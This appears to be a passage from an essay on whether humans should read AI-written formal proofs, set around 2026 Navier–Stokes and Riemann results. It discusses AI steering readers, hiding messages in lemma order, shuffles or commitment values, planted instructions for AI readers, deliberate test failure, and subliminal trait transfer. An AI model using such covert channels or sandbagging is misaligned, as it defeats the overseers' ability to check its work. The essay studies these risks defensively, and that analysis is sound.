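In practice, hardly anyone wants to read stripped code. Meaningful names, comments, a prose exposition and someone to answer questions help most with understanding a proof, but they also give the author room to persuade. An exposition can include a few paragraphs on why the result matters and what people should do next, which look normal in a mathematics paper. A conversation gives the author even more room, and it is the format in which AI beat the debaters. Someone who starts with the bare Lean code and gets stuck will probably ask the AI what it means.

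### Adopting the AI's ideas

Removing names and comments from a proof does little to reduce the influence of its ideas. Of the two proofs about sums of squares, the one that uses complex numbers may lead a reader to consider sums of the form a² + 2b², while the algebraic one probably won't. An AI that chose which proof to show her would affect what she did next without persuading her of anything.

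People want proofs to influence how they work. A number theorist who read a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be disappointed if it changed nothing about how she worked. The worry is that an AI could use this influence to lead mathematicians towards work it wants done, or away from work it doesn't. They might never notice, because the ideas would be good and the theorems true.

There is some evidence that mathematicians take ideas from AI proofs. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) relays a report by the developers of AlphaProof Nexus, a system that writes Lean proofs, that mathematicians found its proof sketches useful for understanding problems, even when the proofs failed. Hackenburg and colleagues have a small result from outside mathematics. They coached debaters by letting them chat with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.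 After about eight hours of this, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Both changes made them more like the AI, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The debaters were deliberately learning from an opponent, though, and nobody has shown that mathematicians pick up an AI's habits without meaning to.

AI proofs also have habits that readers could pick up. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI proofs with those in Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek geometry textbook in which each proof relies on earlier propositions. It looked at which earlier results each proof cited. By this measure, two AI proofs of the same proposition were nearly twice as similar to each other as an AI proof was to a human one, and the pattern held across different models. AI and human proofs were more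 likely to differ when the proofs were more complex.

The result matters for anyone who hopes to detect steering by asking a second AI to prove the same theorem and seeing whether it uses the same ideas. If AI systems tend to build proofs alike, their agreement is little evidence that the ideas are the natural ones. A proof by a person would be a better comparison, which is another reason to hope that Masullo's 900 pages turn out to be correct. However, elementary geometry is very different from research on the zeta function, and a shared style isn't a sign of shared aims.

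### An experiment that nobody has run

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether a verified proof can influence its reader. The existing studies used political conversations, stories, short programs and exam questions, and in most of them readers had minutes rather than weeks with the material.

A suitable experiment would start with theorems that have several quite different proofs. For each theorem, the researchers would pick two follow-up problems of similar difficulty and interest, A and B. They would tell an AI to prove the theorem in a way that makes readers want to work on A, and then tell the same AI to do it again in favour of B. The kernel would have to accept every proof. Mathematicians and graduate students would each get a proof at random, without knowing what the AI had been aiming for, and would study it for a few days in one of four forms:

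- Lean code with the comments removed and the names replaced
- Lean code as the AI wrote it
- an English exposition
- an exposition and a chat with the AI

Afterwards the readers would choose which problem to spend a paid week on. If the readers of stripped code chose A equally often whichever way the AI pushed, the sceptic would have good evidence. If they followed the AI's preference, stripping a proof wouldn't be enough. The researchers could run the same test on a question outside mathematics, with the AI arguing for more supervision of AI in one version and less in the other. They should plant a few false remarks in the expositions to see who notices. They should also ask everyone to adapt the proof to a new case, because the form that influences readers least may also teach them least.

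Finding enough readers would be difficult. A common rule of thumb says that to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of δ between two groups, each group needs about

16 × (σ/δ)²

people, where σ measures how much individual answers vary. If opinions on the outside question vary by 20 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 256 readers in each group. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 1,600. Few research-level theorems have that many people who could follow the proof, so the researchers would probably have to use undergraduate theorems and accept that the results might not carry over.

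A positive result would be more informative than a negative one. If the AI steered people with stripped Lean code, that would show it can be done. A failure would not rule it out, because a more capable AI might still succeed, and an AI that hoped to influence mathematicians later would have a good reason to fail this test on purpose.

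## Counting what is lost when nobody reads the proof

Until someone runs such an experiment, nobody can say how much people gain by leaving an AI's proof unread. The loss is easier to observe, because in the autumn of 2026 AI companies released hundreds of proofs that hardly anyone could read. The proofs were hard to read mostly because they were long, rushed and poorly explained, and the companies weren't trying to protect readers. These cases therefore show what people lose when a proof goes unread, but not whether deliberately keeping a proof from readers does any good.

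### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed could grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second case a singularity, or blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

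On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out while its core shrinks and speeds up. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its energy stays finite. The hard part was keeping the force smooth, because the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become enormous and have to cancel very precisely.

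About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once. They took 88 hours and sent each other 2.7 million messages. Another OpenAI model needed 17 more hours to produce and check a Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* puts the computing cost at roughly $6–10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices. The agents finished on a Saturday. OpenAI published a 166-page paper the following Tuesday and said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

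Most mathematicians believe the theorem because the Lean code compiled, but many who opened the paper were disappointed. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research. He complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how the idea connects to anything else. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting, but that for now it "doesn't teach us much".

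### A Lean proof that doesn't match the paper

Readers who struggled with the paper were wrong to reassure themselves that a kernel had checked it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed this on 6 October in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, where they compared parts of the paper with the corresponding Lean code and found that the two give different arguments.

They begin with a much simpler example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that relies on an incorrect factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial is 1 but this product is −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that the code compiled might well conclude that the original proof was sound.

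The discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes paper are subtler. Its Lemma 8.6 concerns an equation Nφ = F, where F is a known function, φ is unknown, and N measures how fast φ changes in one fixed direction. The lemma bounds φ and its derivatives. In the paper, the bound on φ itself depends on the size of F and its first four derivatives, while in the Lean code it depends on F and its first five.

Both proofs split F into waves and solve the equation for each one by dividing by a number that depends on its frequencies. This number can be tiny. For the wave with frequencies 12 and −5, it is about −0.03 (leaving out a constant), so dividing makes the wave about 34 times larger. Dividing can enlarge a wave in proportion to its frequency, but each derivative of F whose size is known offsets one power of the frequency by forcing the high-frequency waves to be smaller. With four derivatives, the waves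 still shrink like the cube of the frequency after the division, which in two dimensions is fast enough for their total to be finite. The Lean proof has them shrink like the fourth power, so it has to assume one more derivative.

Both totals are finite, so the paper's version of this step may well be right too, but the Lean theorems that Bastounis and colleagues examined don't prove it. The researchers found a larger difference in a bound on the fluid's pressure. The paper cites a published theorem to get this bound. The Lean code replaces that theorem with another argument and reaches a different bound, which they say is hard to compare with the paper's.

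Such mismatches are likely because the AI revises its Lean code until it compiles, and compiling doesn't test whether the code still follows the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the AI has to depart from the paper to get its code to compile.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code proves the theorem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). So people still have the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in her own work will have to check it herself.

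When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it identified the mismatch in a little over three minutes. But they had told it where to look, and checking its answers by hand was slow. They also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a task they rank as harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. That rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people can still compare one paper with one file.

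### The 722 manuscripts

On the same day, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single standard prompt, and that each solution took three hours of computing on average. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because a sign error in one of them ruined a construction that the other two relied on.

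Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step if those papers had come with Lean code, but most of the other papers don't have Lean code either. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's repository lists 300 of the remaining 719 main results, or about 42%, as formalised in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena, excludes files that don't state their paper's main theorem and counts about 250, roughly a third of the release.

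The rest need readers, and one expert spending a week on each would take about nine years. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, objects to companies leaving researchers to do this work unpaid, on texts that may not have been written for people to read. The work is also harder than ordinary refereeing. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians who drafted the Leiden Declaration worried about AI's hard-to-spot errors and wanted extra scrutiny for AI proofs.

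### Methods and questions

The Navier–Stokes result grew out of a method that people had explained well enough for others to reuse. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to the 2021 dissertation of Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who worked with his supervisor, Diego Córdoba, while most of the field relied on computer simulations. They built solutions from infinitely many layers that each behave well alone but together produce a singularity. The weakness of these solutions was that the combined force stopped being smooth. Two AI-assisted efforts started from this work and seem to have overcome that weakness. One was by OpenAI, and the other was by Levent Alpöge and New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who proved related results for simpler equations.

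If Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had announced only that a checker had accepted their theorem, neither effort would have had the layers to build on. The next person working on fluids is now in a similar position. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into Navier–Stokes would probably give researchers a new toolkit, and in time better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. OpenAI's paper may contain some of that toolkit, but nobody can use it until someone works out what it is.

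Joseph Myers describes a less obvious loss in *AI-written mathematical proofs* (2025), a discussion among Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive. A person who kept running into the same nuisance while writing proofs would suspect that the definitions needed changing, but an AI might write a thousand tidy proofs from badly chosen definitions without flagging the problem.

Mathematicians also stand to lose good open problems. Willison (2026) quotes Terence Tao's warning that companies are mining them in a non-renewable way. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that other people had solved two of the Clay problems. Tao worries that if a rumour can set off an effort on this scale, researchers have a reason to stop sharing their most promising ideas. This would be a serious loss, but a better-written paper from OpenAI wouldn't have prevented it.

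### What people learn on the way

In November 2025, well before any of these results, Tao wrote on Zulip that an AI's proof can pass every test and still lack a "penumbra" of insight. People who look for a proof gain this insight by trying different strategies, comparing them with earlier work and learning from their failures. Most of it stays with them as skill, but some reaches their readers through small choices, such as the order in which they introduce the parts of an argument or a change to the usual notation.

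Eric Vergo replied that an AI's failed attempts could be more useful than a person's, because people forget things and wipe their blackboards, while software can store every attempt. Tao agreed that the records of an AI system he had used were in some ways more interesting than its final results. But another participant, Timothy Chow, pointed out that recording every wrong turn can make an argument harder to follow. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, which would take a person more than twenty working years to read at one a minute. The messages would also give an untrusted author more text with which to influence people.

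Tao (2026) returned to the subject in *Math 2.0*, the slides for a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026. He argues that solving problems was a good proxy for deeper goals while proofs were scarce, because a solution usually required expertise. Now that AI has made proofs abundant, he thinks the proxy has become misaligned with those goals, and that pursuing it blindly harms mathematics. He also says that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even with massive computing power.

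The best-known protest had come a month earlier, on 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, when 25 Fields medallists including Tao published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). It describes how mathematicians used to give talks about the solution to a famous problem, argue over it and simplify it, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. Companies now rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. The declaration warns that without mathematicians willing to develop AI's ideas, the "human transmission chain" would be lost. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who also signed, compares the difference to that between climbing Everest and being airdropped on the summit, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*.

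Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but wouldn't sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He started with cubes, wrote down the differences between neighbouring ones, and then took the differences of the differences:

```
1    8    27    64    125
   7    19    37    61
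     12    18    24
        6     6
```

For cubes, the rows of differences end in a constant, 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. Gowers found that the rows for fourth powers end in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and so on. This got him no closer to proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but it helped him understand difference sequences much better when a teacher later explained them. So he accepts that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve, but he objects to the idea that understanding is the right main goal for every mathematician. Some people, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. They would lose less than Maynard if nobody could read a proof, though they would still miss the fun of finding it.

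Others thought the declaration blamed the wrong people. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they publish. He thinks it would be strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being good at it. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Sanderson suggests giving academic credit for new explanations too.

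The immediate harm falls mostly on young researchers. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao says some may lose years of work. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had solved entire research programmes, leaving young researchers little time to adapt. For a doctoral student whose problem has been solved, it hardly matters whether the solution is readable. A readable one may even be worse, because it would also take away her chance to be the first to explain why the theorem is true.

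### Someone to answer for the result

When a reader finds a gap in a person's proof, she can write to the author, who can often fill it. Emily Riehl, a mathematician who has proposed stricter standards for AI-generated proofs, said on Zulip that this is one reason human proofs are more reliable than their text suggests. The Navier–Stokes paper has no such author. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author, although it acknowledges the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

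In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objects that nobody can reasonably claim to be responsible for a document like Alpöge's proof, or even to understand it. It says companies seem to have designed this way of working to excuse people from responsibility. It adds that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct.

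The point about certainty is the weakest, because the association wrote on the day of the release, before volunteers had finished their checks, and no long human proof offers full certainty. Responsibility is a better complaint. Someone has to answer for the formal statement and for having run the checks, but people can do both without reading the proof. OpenAI also showed that a company can withdraw a faulty paper within a day. But nobody can explain an unread proof, or say from knowledge of the argument whether it would still hold if the assumptions changed.

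### What a wall would cost

Suppose a rule let a proof checker read an untrusted AI's proofs but barred people from reading them. The rule would cause some of the same losses that occurred in 2026, but other losses had causes that it would not affect or would even remove.

| Loss | Main cause in 2026 | Effect of a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Methods others can reuse | Length, haste and poor writing | Total loss, until people find another proof |
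| New questions | Companies rushing at open problems | Loses the questions that a proof's ideas suggest |
| Training | AI solving problems before students can | Little change; the theorem still needs explaining |
| Someone who can explain the result | Nobody had mastered the argument | Total loss, though people can still answer for the statement |
| Errors only a reader would notice | Papers without matching Lean code | Removes misleading papers, but not badly chosen statements |

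The kernels' check of the Lean code is as reliable as it was before Bastounis and colleagues found the mismatch between the paper and the code. Some people take the mismatch as a reason to read AI proofs. It is a good reason to read the paper if there is one, but behind a wall there would be no paper for anyone to mistake for what the kernel had checked.

The wall's greatest harm would be the loss of methods. In 2026 people could at least hope to recover them. Gómez-Serrano expects to learn something from a rewritten Navier–Stokes paper, and Buckmaster, who apologised for his own rushed papers, says that one already has the key ideas in its introduction. A wall would rule out both rewrites and explanatory introductions. Long or rushed papers delay understanding, perhaps by years, but a permanent wall would prevent people from ever getting it from that proof.

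Company secrecy restricts access as a wall would, but for a different purpose and with a different reach. Outsiders couldn't use the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof or question it about its reasoning, and OpenAI has withheld a later proof, about the Yang–Mills equations of physics, entirely from the public. The company's own staff and advisers can still see the text in such cases. If the text could influence its readers, they would be exposed first, and outsiders would be unable to notice.

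### Understanding as a safeguard

The strictest wall might also make people less safe, because people who understand an AI's work can catch problems that a kernel can't. The Association for Human Mathematics objects to scientists entrusting their research to machines that AI companies control. Tao says in the summary of his Caltech lecture that mathematical understanding helps to align the applications of mathematics with the real world. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, a report by the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences quoted by Tao (2026), says that people will still be needed to judge how reliable AI's results are.

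One worry is that people will come to depend on the AI. The railway engineer who asked for a new theorem with a longer stopping distance didn't need to understand the old proof, but only because the AI could write another. If the AI's owner raised the price or switched it off, she would have to start again. If the AI had aims of its own, it could choose when to help her.

People may also not notice when the AI has answered the wrong question. Suppose an insurer asks an AI whether the equations behind its flood forecasts can break down. The AI replies that they can, and supplies the Navier–Stokes certificate. The theorem is true, but it is about an idealised fluid that can be divided forever, pushed by a force constructed to make the equations break down. Real water is made of molecules, and Quanta Magazine says that such singularities have no immediate practical consequences. Anyone who knows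 about fluids could quickly explain this to the insurer, but someone who knew only that a kernel had accepted the theorem might start cancelling policies.

The expert in this story needs to know the subject and read the theorem, but she doesn't need to have read the 166 pages. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind who also replied to the Fields medallists, goes further and calls understanding a luxury in some sense. He compares AI proofs to satellite navigation, which people use happily without any expertise. Drivers can do this because some engineers understand the satellites, and because drivers can see when the directions lead into a lake. Noticing an error in a theorem about fluids takes training.

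People get that training largely by studying proofs. One unread proof makes very little difference. But if a whole generation received only certificates, fewer and fewer people would be able to write a formal statement or recognise a bad one, and a wall depends on people who can do both. The safeguard argument is therefore much stronger against a general and permanent wall than against leaving any single proof unread.

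There is an obvious reply. If an AI can mislead its readers, they aren't much of a safeguard, and adding more of them may not help. Suppose each reader has a 30% chance of noticing a fault. If five readers judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

If five readers all learn the subject from the same clever explanation, it may draw their attention away from the same fault, and the chance that any of them finds it could be hardly better than 30%. They might even vouch for the faulty step. That would be worse than having no readers, since other people would trust them and stop looking.

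This reply is right about experts who learn from the AI they are supposed to be checking. It is much weaker against the insurer's adviser, who learned about fluids from books and colleagues unconnected to OpenAI's system. She may make mistakes, but the AI has no control over which ones, and no kernel can do her job. The safeguard argument therefore supports keeping people who know the subject well, but it gives little reason to have them study an untrusted AI's own account of it.

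The two will be hard to keep apart if AI systems start to create whole subjects. The classification of finite simple groups is an old human theorem, yet the meaning of Axiom's formal version already depends on thousands of lines of AI-written definitions. A field that AI had developed from the beginning would have no human textbook. People would have to learn it from an author they didn't trust or rely on theorems whose meaning they couldn't judge.

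## Choosing how much to release, and to whom

People who don't want to read an untrusted AI's proof in full can still release parts of it. The options range from a bare yes to an open conversation with the AI. Further down this table, the reader generally learns more and the AI has more choices to make.

| Release | What a reader can learn | What the author can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict alone | The theorem has a proof | Whether to supply one |
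| The list of known theorems used | Which parts of mathematics the proof draws on | The route, including detours that put a theorem on the list |
| The statements of the lemmas | The main stages of the argument | Which stages to go through |
| The formal proof without names or comments | Every step | Any steps the kernel will accept |
| A version rewritten by another program | The same, perhaps shorter or better organised | Whatever the rewriting leaves alone |
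| An exposition by a different model | Why the argument works, if that model understood it | The ideas, and anything in the proof that sways the model |
| The author's own exposition | Why the argument works, from the system that found it | Emphasis, omissions and asides |
| Questions and answers | Whatever the reader thinks to ask | All of that, adapted to each reader |

A short program that people can inspect can produce any of the first four releases from the AI's file. The AI then writes only for the kernel, and the program copies out whatever people have decided to see. For the releases in the later rows, someone usually has to choose the wording, and an AI is likely to do it.

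An expert could learn a lot from even the short list of known theorems. Root.cz reports that the Riemann proof connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, both of which number theorists know well. Someone who learned only that would have a good idea of what to read next. Sometimes a few symbols are enough. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the note that announced the proof, in which Alpöge picks out one line to "make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs". The argument uses a chain of theta lifts, which carry functions with many symmetries from one setting to another. Claude suggested a chain of length √X to study the primes up to X.

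Of the options in the table, releasing the statements of the lemmas probably offers the best balance of understanding and safety. In the second proof about sums of two squares, the lemma that the norm of a product is the product of the norms is most of the idea, and a reader who knows complex numbers can supply the rest. Each lemma could be given to someone to prove without seeing the AI's version. If everyone succeeded, the finished proof would follow the AI's plan without containing any of its proof text.

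This works less well if the lemmas depend on definitions that the AI invented, because people then have to read those too. Alpöge's archive also has around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, so somebody would have to choose which ones to show. A fixed rule, such as showing the twenty that the largest number of other lemmas rely on, would give the AI less influence over the choice than asking it for the highlights.

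### Counting what could get through

One way to compare releases is to count their bits. An author who can freely choose the contents of an n-bit file can send any of 2ⁿ messages.

A thousand yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits, provided that people fix the questions and the time of each answer beforehand. The limit is lower if the AI can't prove all the theorems. If it has proofs of only 300, it can choose whether to supply each of those but can't fake a yes for the other 700, so it can send at most 300 bits.

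Mathlib has 285,000 theorems, and the number of ways to pick fifty of them gives

log₂ C(285,000, 50) ≈ 692 bits

A list of fifty known theorems gives the AI less room to influence readers than a thousand verdicts do, but a number theorist could learn far more from the list about how a proof works.

Next, suppose people see the statements of twenty independent lemmas, which the AI could put in any of 20! orders. This gives it

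log₂(20!) ≈ 61 bits

That is enough to spell out any twelve letters. A program can remove all 61 bits by sorting the lemmas according to a fixed rule, such as alphabetically by statement. It shouldn't sort them by name, because the AI chose the names. The program should also put each statement into a standard form. Otherwise the AI could still encode one bit per lemma by choosing between a ≤ b and b ≥ a, which mean the same thing in Lean.

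The limit for the full archive is the size of the smallest file from which people can rebuild everything else. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, citing the website Kingy.ai, gives the archive's size as roughly 239 million bytes, or about 1.9 billion bits. This is probably the compressed size, since it comes to only 14 bytes for each of the 17 million lines. If the figure is right, the compressed archive is the smallest such file known. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* puts the export that the kernels checked at 61,570,595,788 bytes, or about 493 billion bits. But Lean generates the export mechanically from the source, so the larger file doesn't give the author any extra choices.

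All these figures are upper limits, and none of them measures harm. The kernel rejects almost every possible file, so an author who has to supply a valid proof can use only a fraction of those 1.9 billion bits for anything else. A hidden message also has no effect unless somebody decodes it. The threat Christiano imagines would fit into a thousand verdicts if it were twenty words long, but it wouldn't frighten readers who saw only a string of yeses and noes. But a single bit can be disastrous if people have asked which of two policies to adopt and intend to follow the answer. Counting bits is most useful for comparing two versions of the same release, such as a list of lemmas before and after sorting.

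### Asking for the shortest proof

If the AI had to hand over the shortest proof of a theorem, and the alphabetically first if several tied, readers could see every step and know that the AI hadn't chosen any of them.

Unfortunately, somebody would have to confirm that no shorter proof exists. For a proof of just 100 bits, there are

2¹⁰⁰ − 1 ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

shorter strings of bits to rule out. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would take about 40 billion years. And 100 bits is only about a dozen characters, half the length of the one-line proof that "p and q" implies "q and p". Cleverer searches can skip most of the strings, but nobody knows a method that is quick in general, or a short certificate that would convince a checker that the search had missed nothing. The AI could always offer a longish proof and claim that it had found nothing better.

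A proof's length is a poor guide to how short it could be, as the Riemann proof shows. In his announcement Alpöge predicted that others would massively simplify the argument, "likely immediately". Volunteers first tried removing code the final theorem never used, in a project called rh-trim. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, this could remove only about 8% of the lines, and the trimmed version never compiled. Then Luke Sernau's team cut the proof by more than 99.5%, to 76,000 lines. Even that may be far from the minimum. A commenter called jychang said he had finished about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines, using one agent on a $100 ChatGPT plan. If the rest was no harder, the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines.

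Trimming unused lemmas failed because a proof can use every step and still be longer than necessary. To show that 10 is even, someone could first show that 20 is a multiple of 4 and then halve both numbers. The step about 20 is unnecessary, but a program that looks for unused lemmas will keep it because the conclusion depends on it. An AI could route a proof through a particular idea in the same way to make readers come across it.

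Sernau's team removed detours from the proof by unrolling the definitions into one long, flat argument, looking for simplifications across it, and then packing it up again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. A simple program can do the unrolling, but the rest takes mathematical judgement, and Claude, the original author, wrote all the new code and documentation. If Claude had been trying to steer readers, the rewrite would have given it a second chance, although with much less room. If the new lines compress about as well as the old ones, the compact version's limit is roughly 8.5 million bits instead of 1.9 billion.

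Unrolling everything and leaving it that way would at least remove the author's choice of lemmas, and everyone who ran the same program would get the same result. But the file could become enormous. If a proof has thirty lemmas after the first, and each uses the one before it twice, the unrolled version contains 2³⁰ copies of the first lemma, more than a billion. Nobody could learn anything from reading it. Two proofs based on different ideas would also usually stay different after unrolling, so the AI would still have decided which idea people saw.

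Brevity and readability also conflict. Sernau's readable version has four times as many lines of code as the compact one, plus about 177,000 lines of comments, documentation and blank space. An author has the most freedom in the comments and documentation.

People could instead ask several AI systems for proofs and keep the shortest. This wouldn't guarantee the shortest possible proof, but an AI that padded its proof would risk losing to one that didn't, unless the systems were coordinating. A short proof is also easier for ordinary people to check. ITHome reports that the original archive took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact version takes an hour or two on a 12-core computer with 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already built.

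### Zero-knowledge and sealed proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, a tool from cryptography, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so it seems ideal for this problem. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s.

Suppose an AI knows how to colour a certain map with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ, and wants to convince a checker without giving the colouring away. It shuffles the three colours at random, colours the map and covers every region. The checker picks a border, and the AI uncovers the two regions on either side. If they have the same colour, the checker has caught it cheating. If not, they start again with a new shuffle. On a map with 100 borders, an AI without a valid colouring would survive each round with a probability of at most 99%. Its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds would be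 at most

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 23,000

The checker never learns the colouring, because each round reveals only two different colours in a random arrangement. The method also works for formal proofs, since a computer can turn the question of whether a theorem has a proof of a given length into a question about colouring a map.

The AI does the shuffling, so it could choose the shuffles to carry a hidden message instead of making them at random. Each round reveals one of six ordered pairs of colours, which is up to 2.6 bits, so 1,000 rounds could carry about 2,600 bits. An accomplice who already knew the colouring could work out every shuffle. A digital version could carry even more, because the AI also has to send an encrypted cover for every region. Zero knowledge protects an honest prover's secret from a nosy checker, but people who distrust the AI need protection from the prover. They could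 have a machine handle the whole exchange and look only at the verdict, though an ordinary kernel might serve them just as well.

Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful if people run the prover themselves. If only the verdict is released, somebody runs the kernel and everyone else has to believe what they report. This wasn't a problem for the Riemann proof, because Alpöge had published the code and anyone with a powerful enough computer could check it. If the proof had been kept private, only the few people in charge of the checker could have vouched for it.

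Those few people could publish a zero-knowledge proof that the kernel had accepted the file. Their own software would do the shuffling, so the AI couldn't choose any messages, and the public could confirm the kernel's verdict without seeing the file. For 17 million lines, this would probably take a great deal of computation. The same method would work for a proof whose content was dangerous, such as a fast way to break encryption, since a company could convince users that their system was weak without showing anyone how to attack it.

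Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose something simpler for decisions that people may later have to justify, such as a tax calculation. The AI gives an answer with a formal proof that it follows the published rules, and an independent checker validates the proof. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the proof in a ledger that allows additions but not deletions. The commitment keeps the proof secret and prevents anyone from swapping it later. The user reveals the proof only for an audit.

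The railway engineers could work this way, running trains based on the checker's verdict and keeping the proof sealed. After a near miss, an auditor could open the proof and be sure it was the one the checker had accepted. The engineers' software should do the sealing, though, because a commitment includes a random number. An AI that generated its own could try about a million numbers until the first 20 bits of the seal matched a chosen pattern. Avni and colleagues' scheme also doesn't cover whether the rules themselves are written correctly, so the auditor would need to read those too.

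### When the reader is another AI

People who want an explanation without reading the author's own words can ask a different model to write one from the stripped code. If they give the code to models from two companies, they can also compare the explanations and ask about anything that appears in only one.

However, the second model also reads the proof, and the proof might affect it. A crude way to influence the model is to put instructions in the text, such as a comment saying that any AI reading the file should describe the file's author as trustworthy. This can work because language models sometimes follow instructions they find in documents. Removing names and comments eliminates the easiest places to put such instructions.

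In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on its traits through lists of numbers. They told a model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and filtered out everything else it wrote. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another experiment, the first model had learned to behave badly from training on insecure code. Training on its numbers made some copies behave badly too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

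Nobody could have spotted the preference for owls by reading the numbers, and filtering by meaning couldn't remove it. This is a concern for stripped proofs, which also look meaningless to most readers, but the effect depended on the two models having the same starting point. It generally disappeared when the numbers came from one base model and the student was built on another. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, a small step of training on another model's output moves a student towards that model if both began with the same internal values. The effect came from training, since a model didn't acquire the preference when the researchers only put the lists into its prompt.

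In later work, Schrodi and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) traced the transfer largely to a small number of places where models with different preferences would have written something different. Small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it, which is encouraging for anyone who plans to rewrite a proof before an AI learns from it. But Draganov and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a related attack that works across different models and that filtering the data doesn't stop. They designed the attack to use ordinary text, so it doesn't show that a Lean proof could do the same.

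These experiments give little reason to worry about a model that reads a proof once to explain it, especially if a different company's model wrote the proof. They matter more once the proof is published, because developers train new models on published code, and code that a kernel has accepted is attractive training data. ITHome reports that Alpöge's archive is seven times the size of Mathlib. If a developer trained on both, about seven in every eight lines of Lean would come from one proof written with Claude. If the new model also shared Claude's starting point, the set-up would resemble the one in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect. Publishing a proof for mathematicians therefore also gives it to future AI systems, unless developers agree to leave it out of their training data.

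In practice, people haven't kept the AIs that write proofs separate from the AIs that explain them. Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini together for his account of the Riemann proof. Codex and Gemini came from companies that had no part in the original proof, which is better than having no independent models, but a cautious reader would have left Claude out.

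### The Yang–Mills proof

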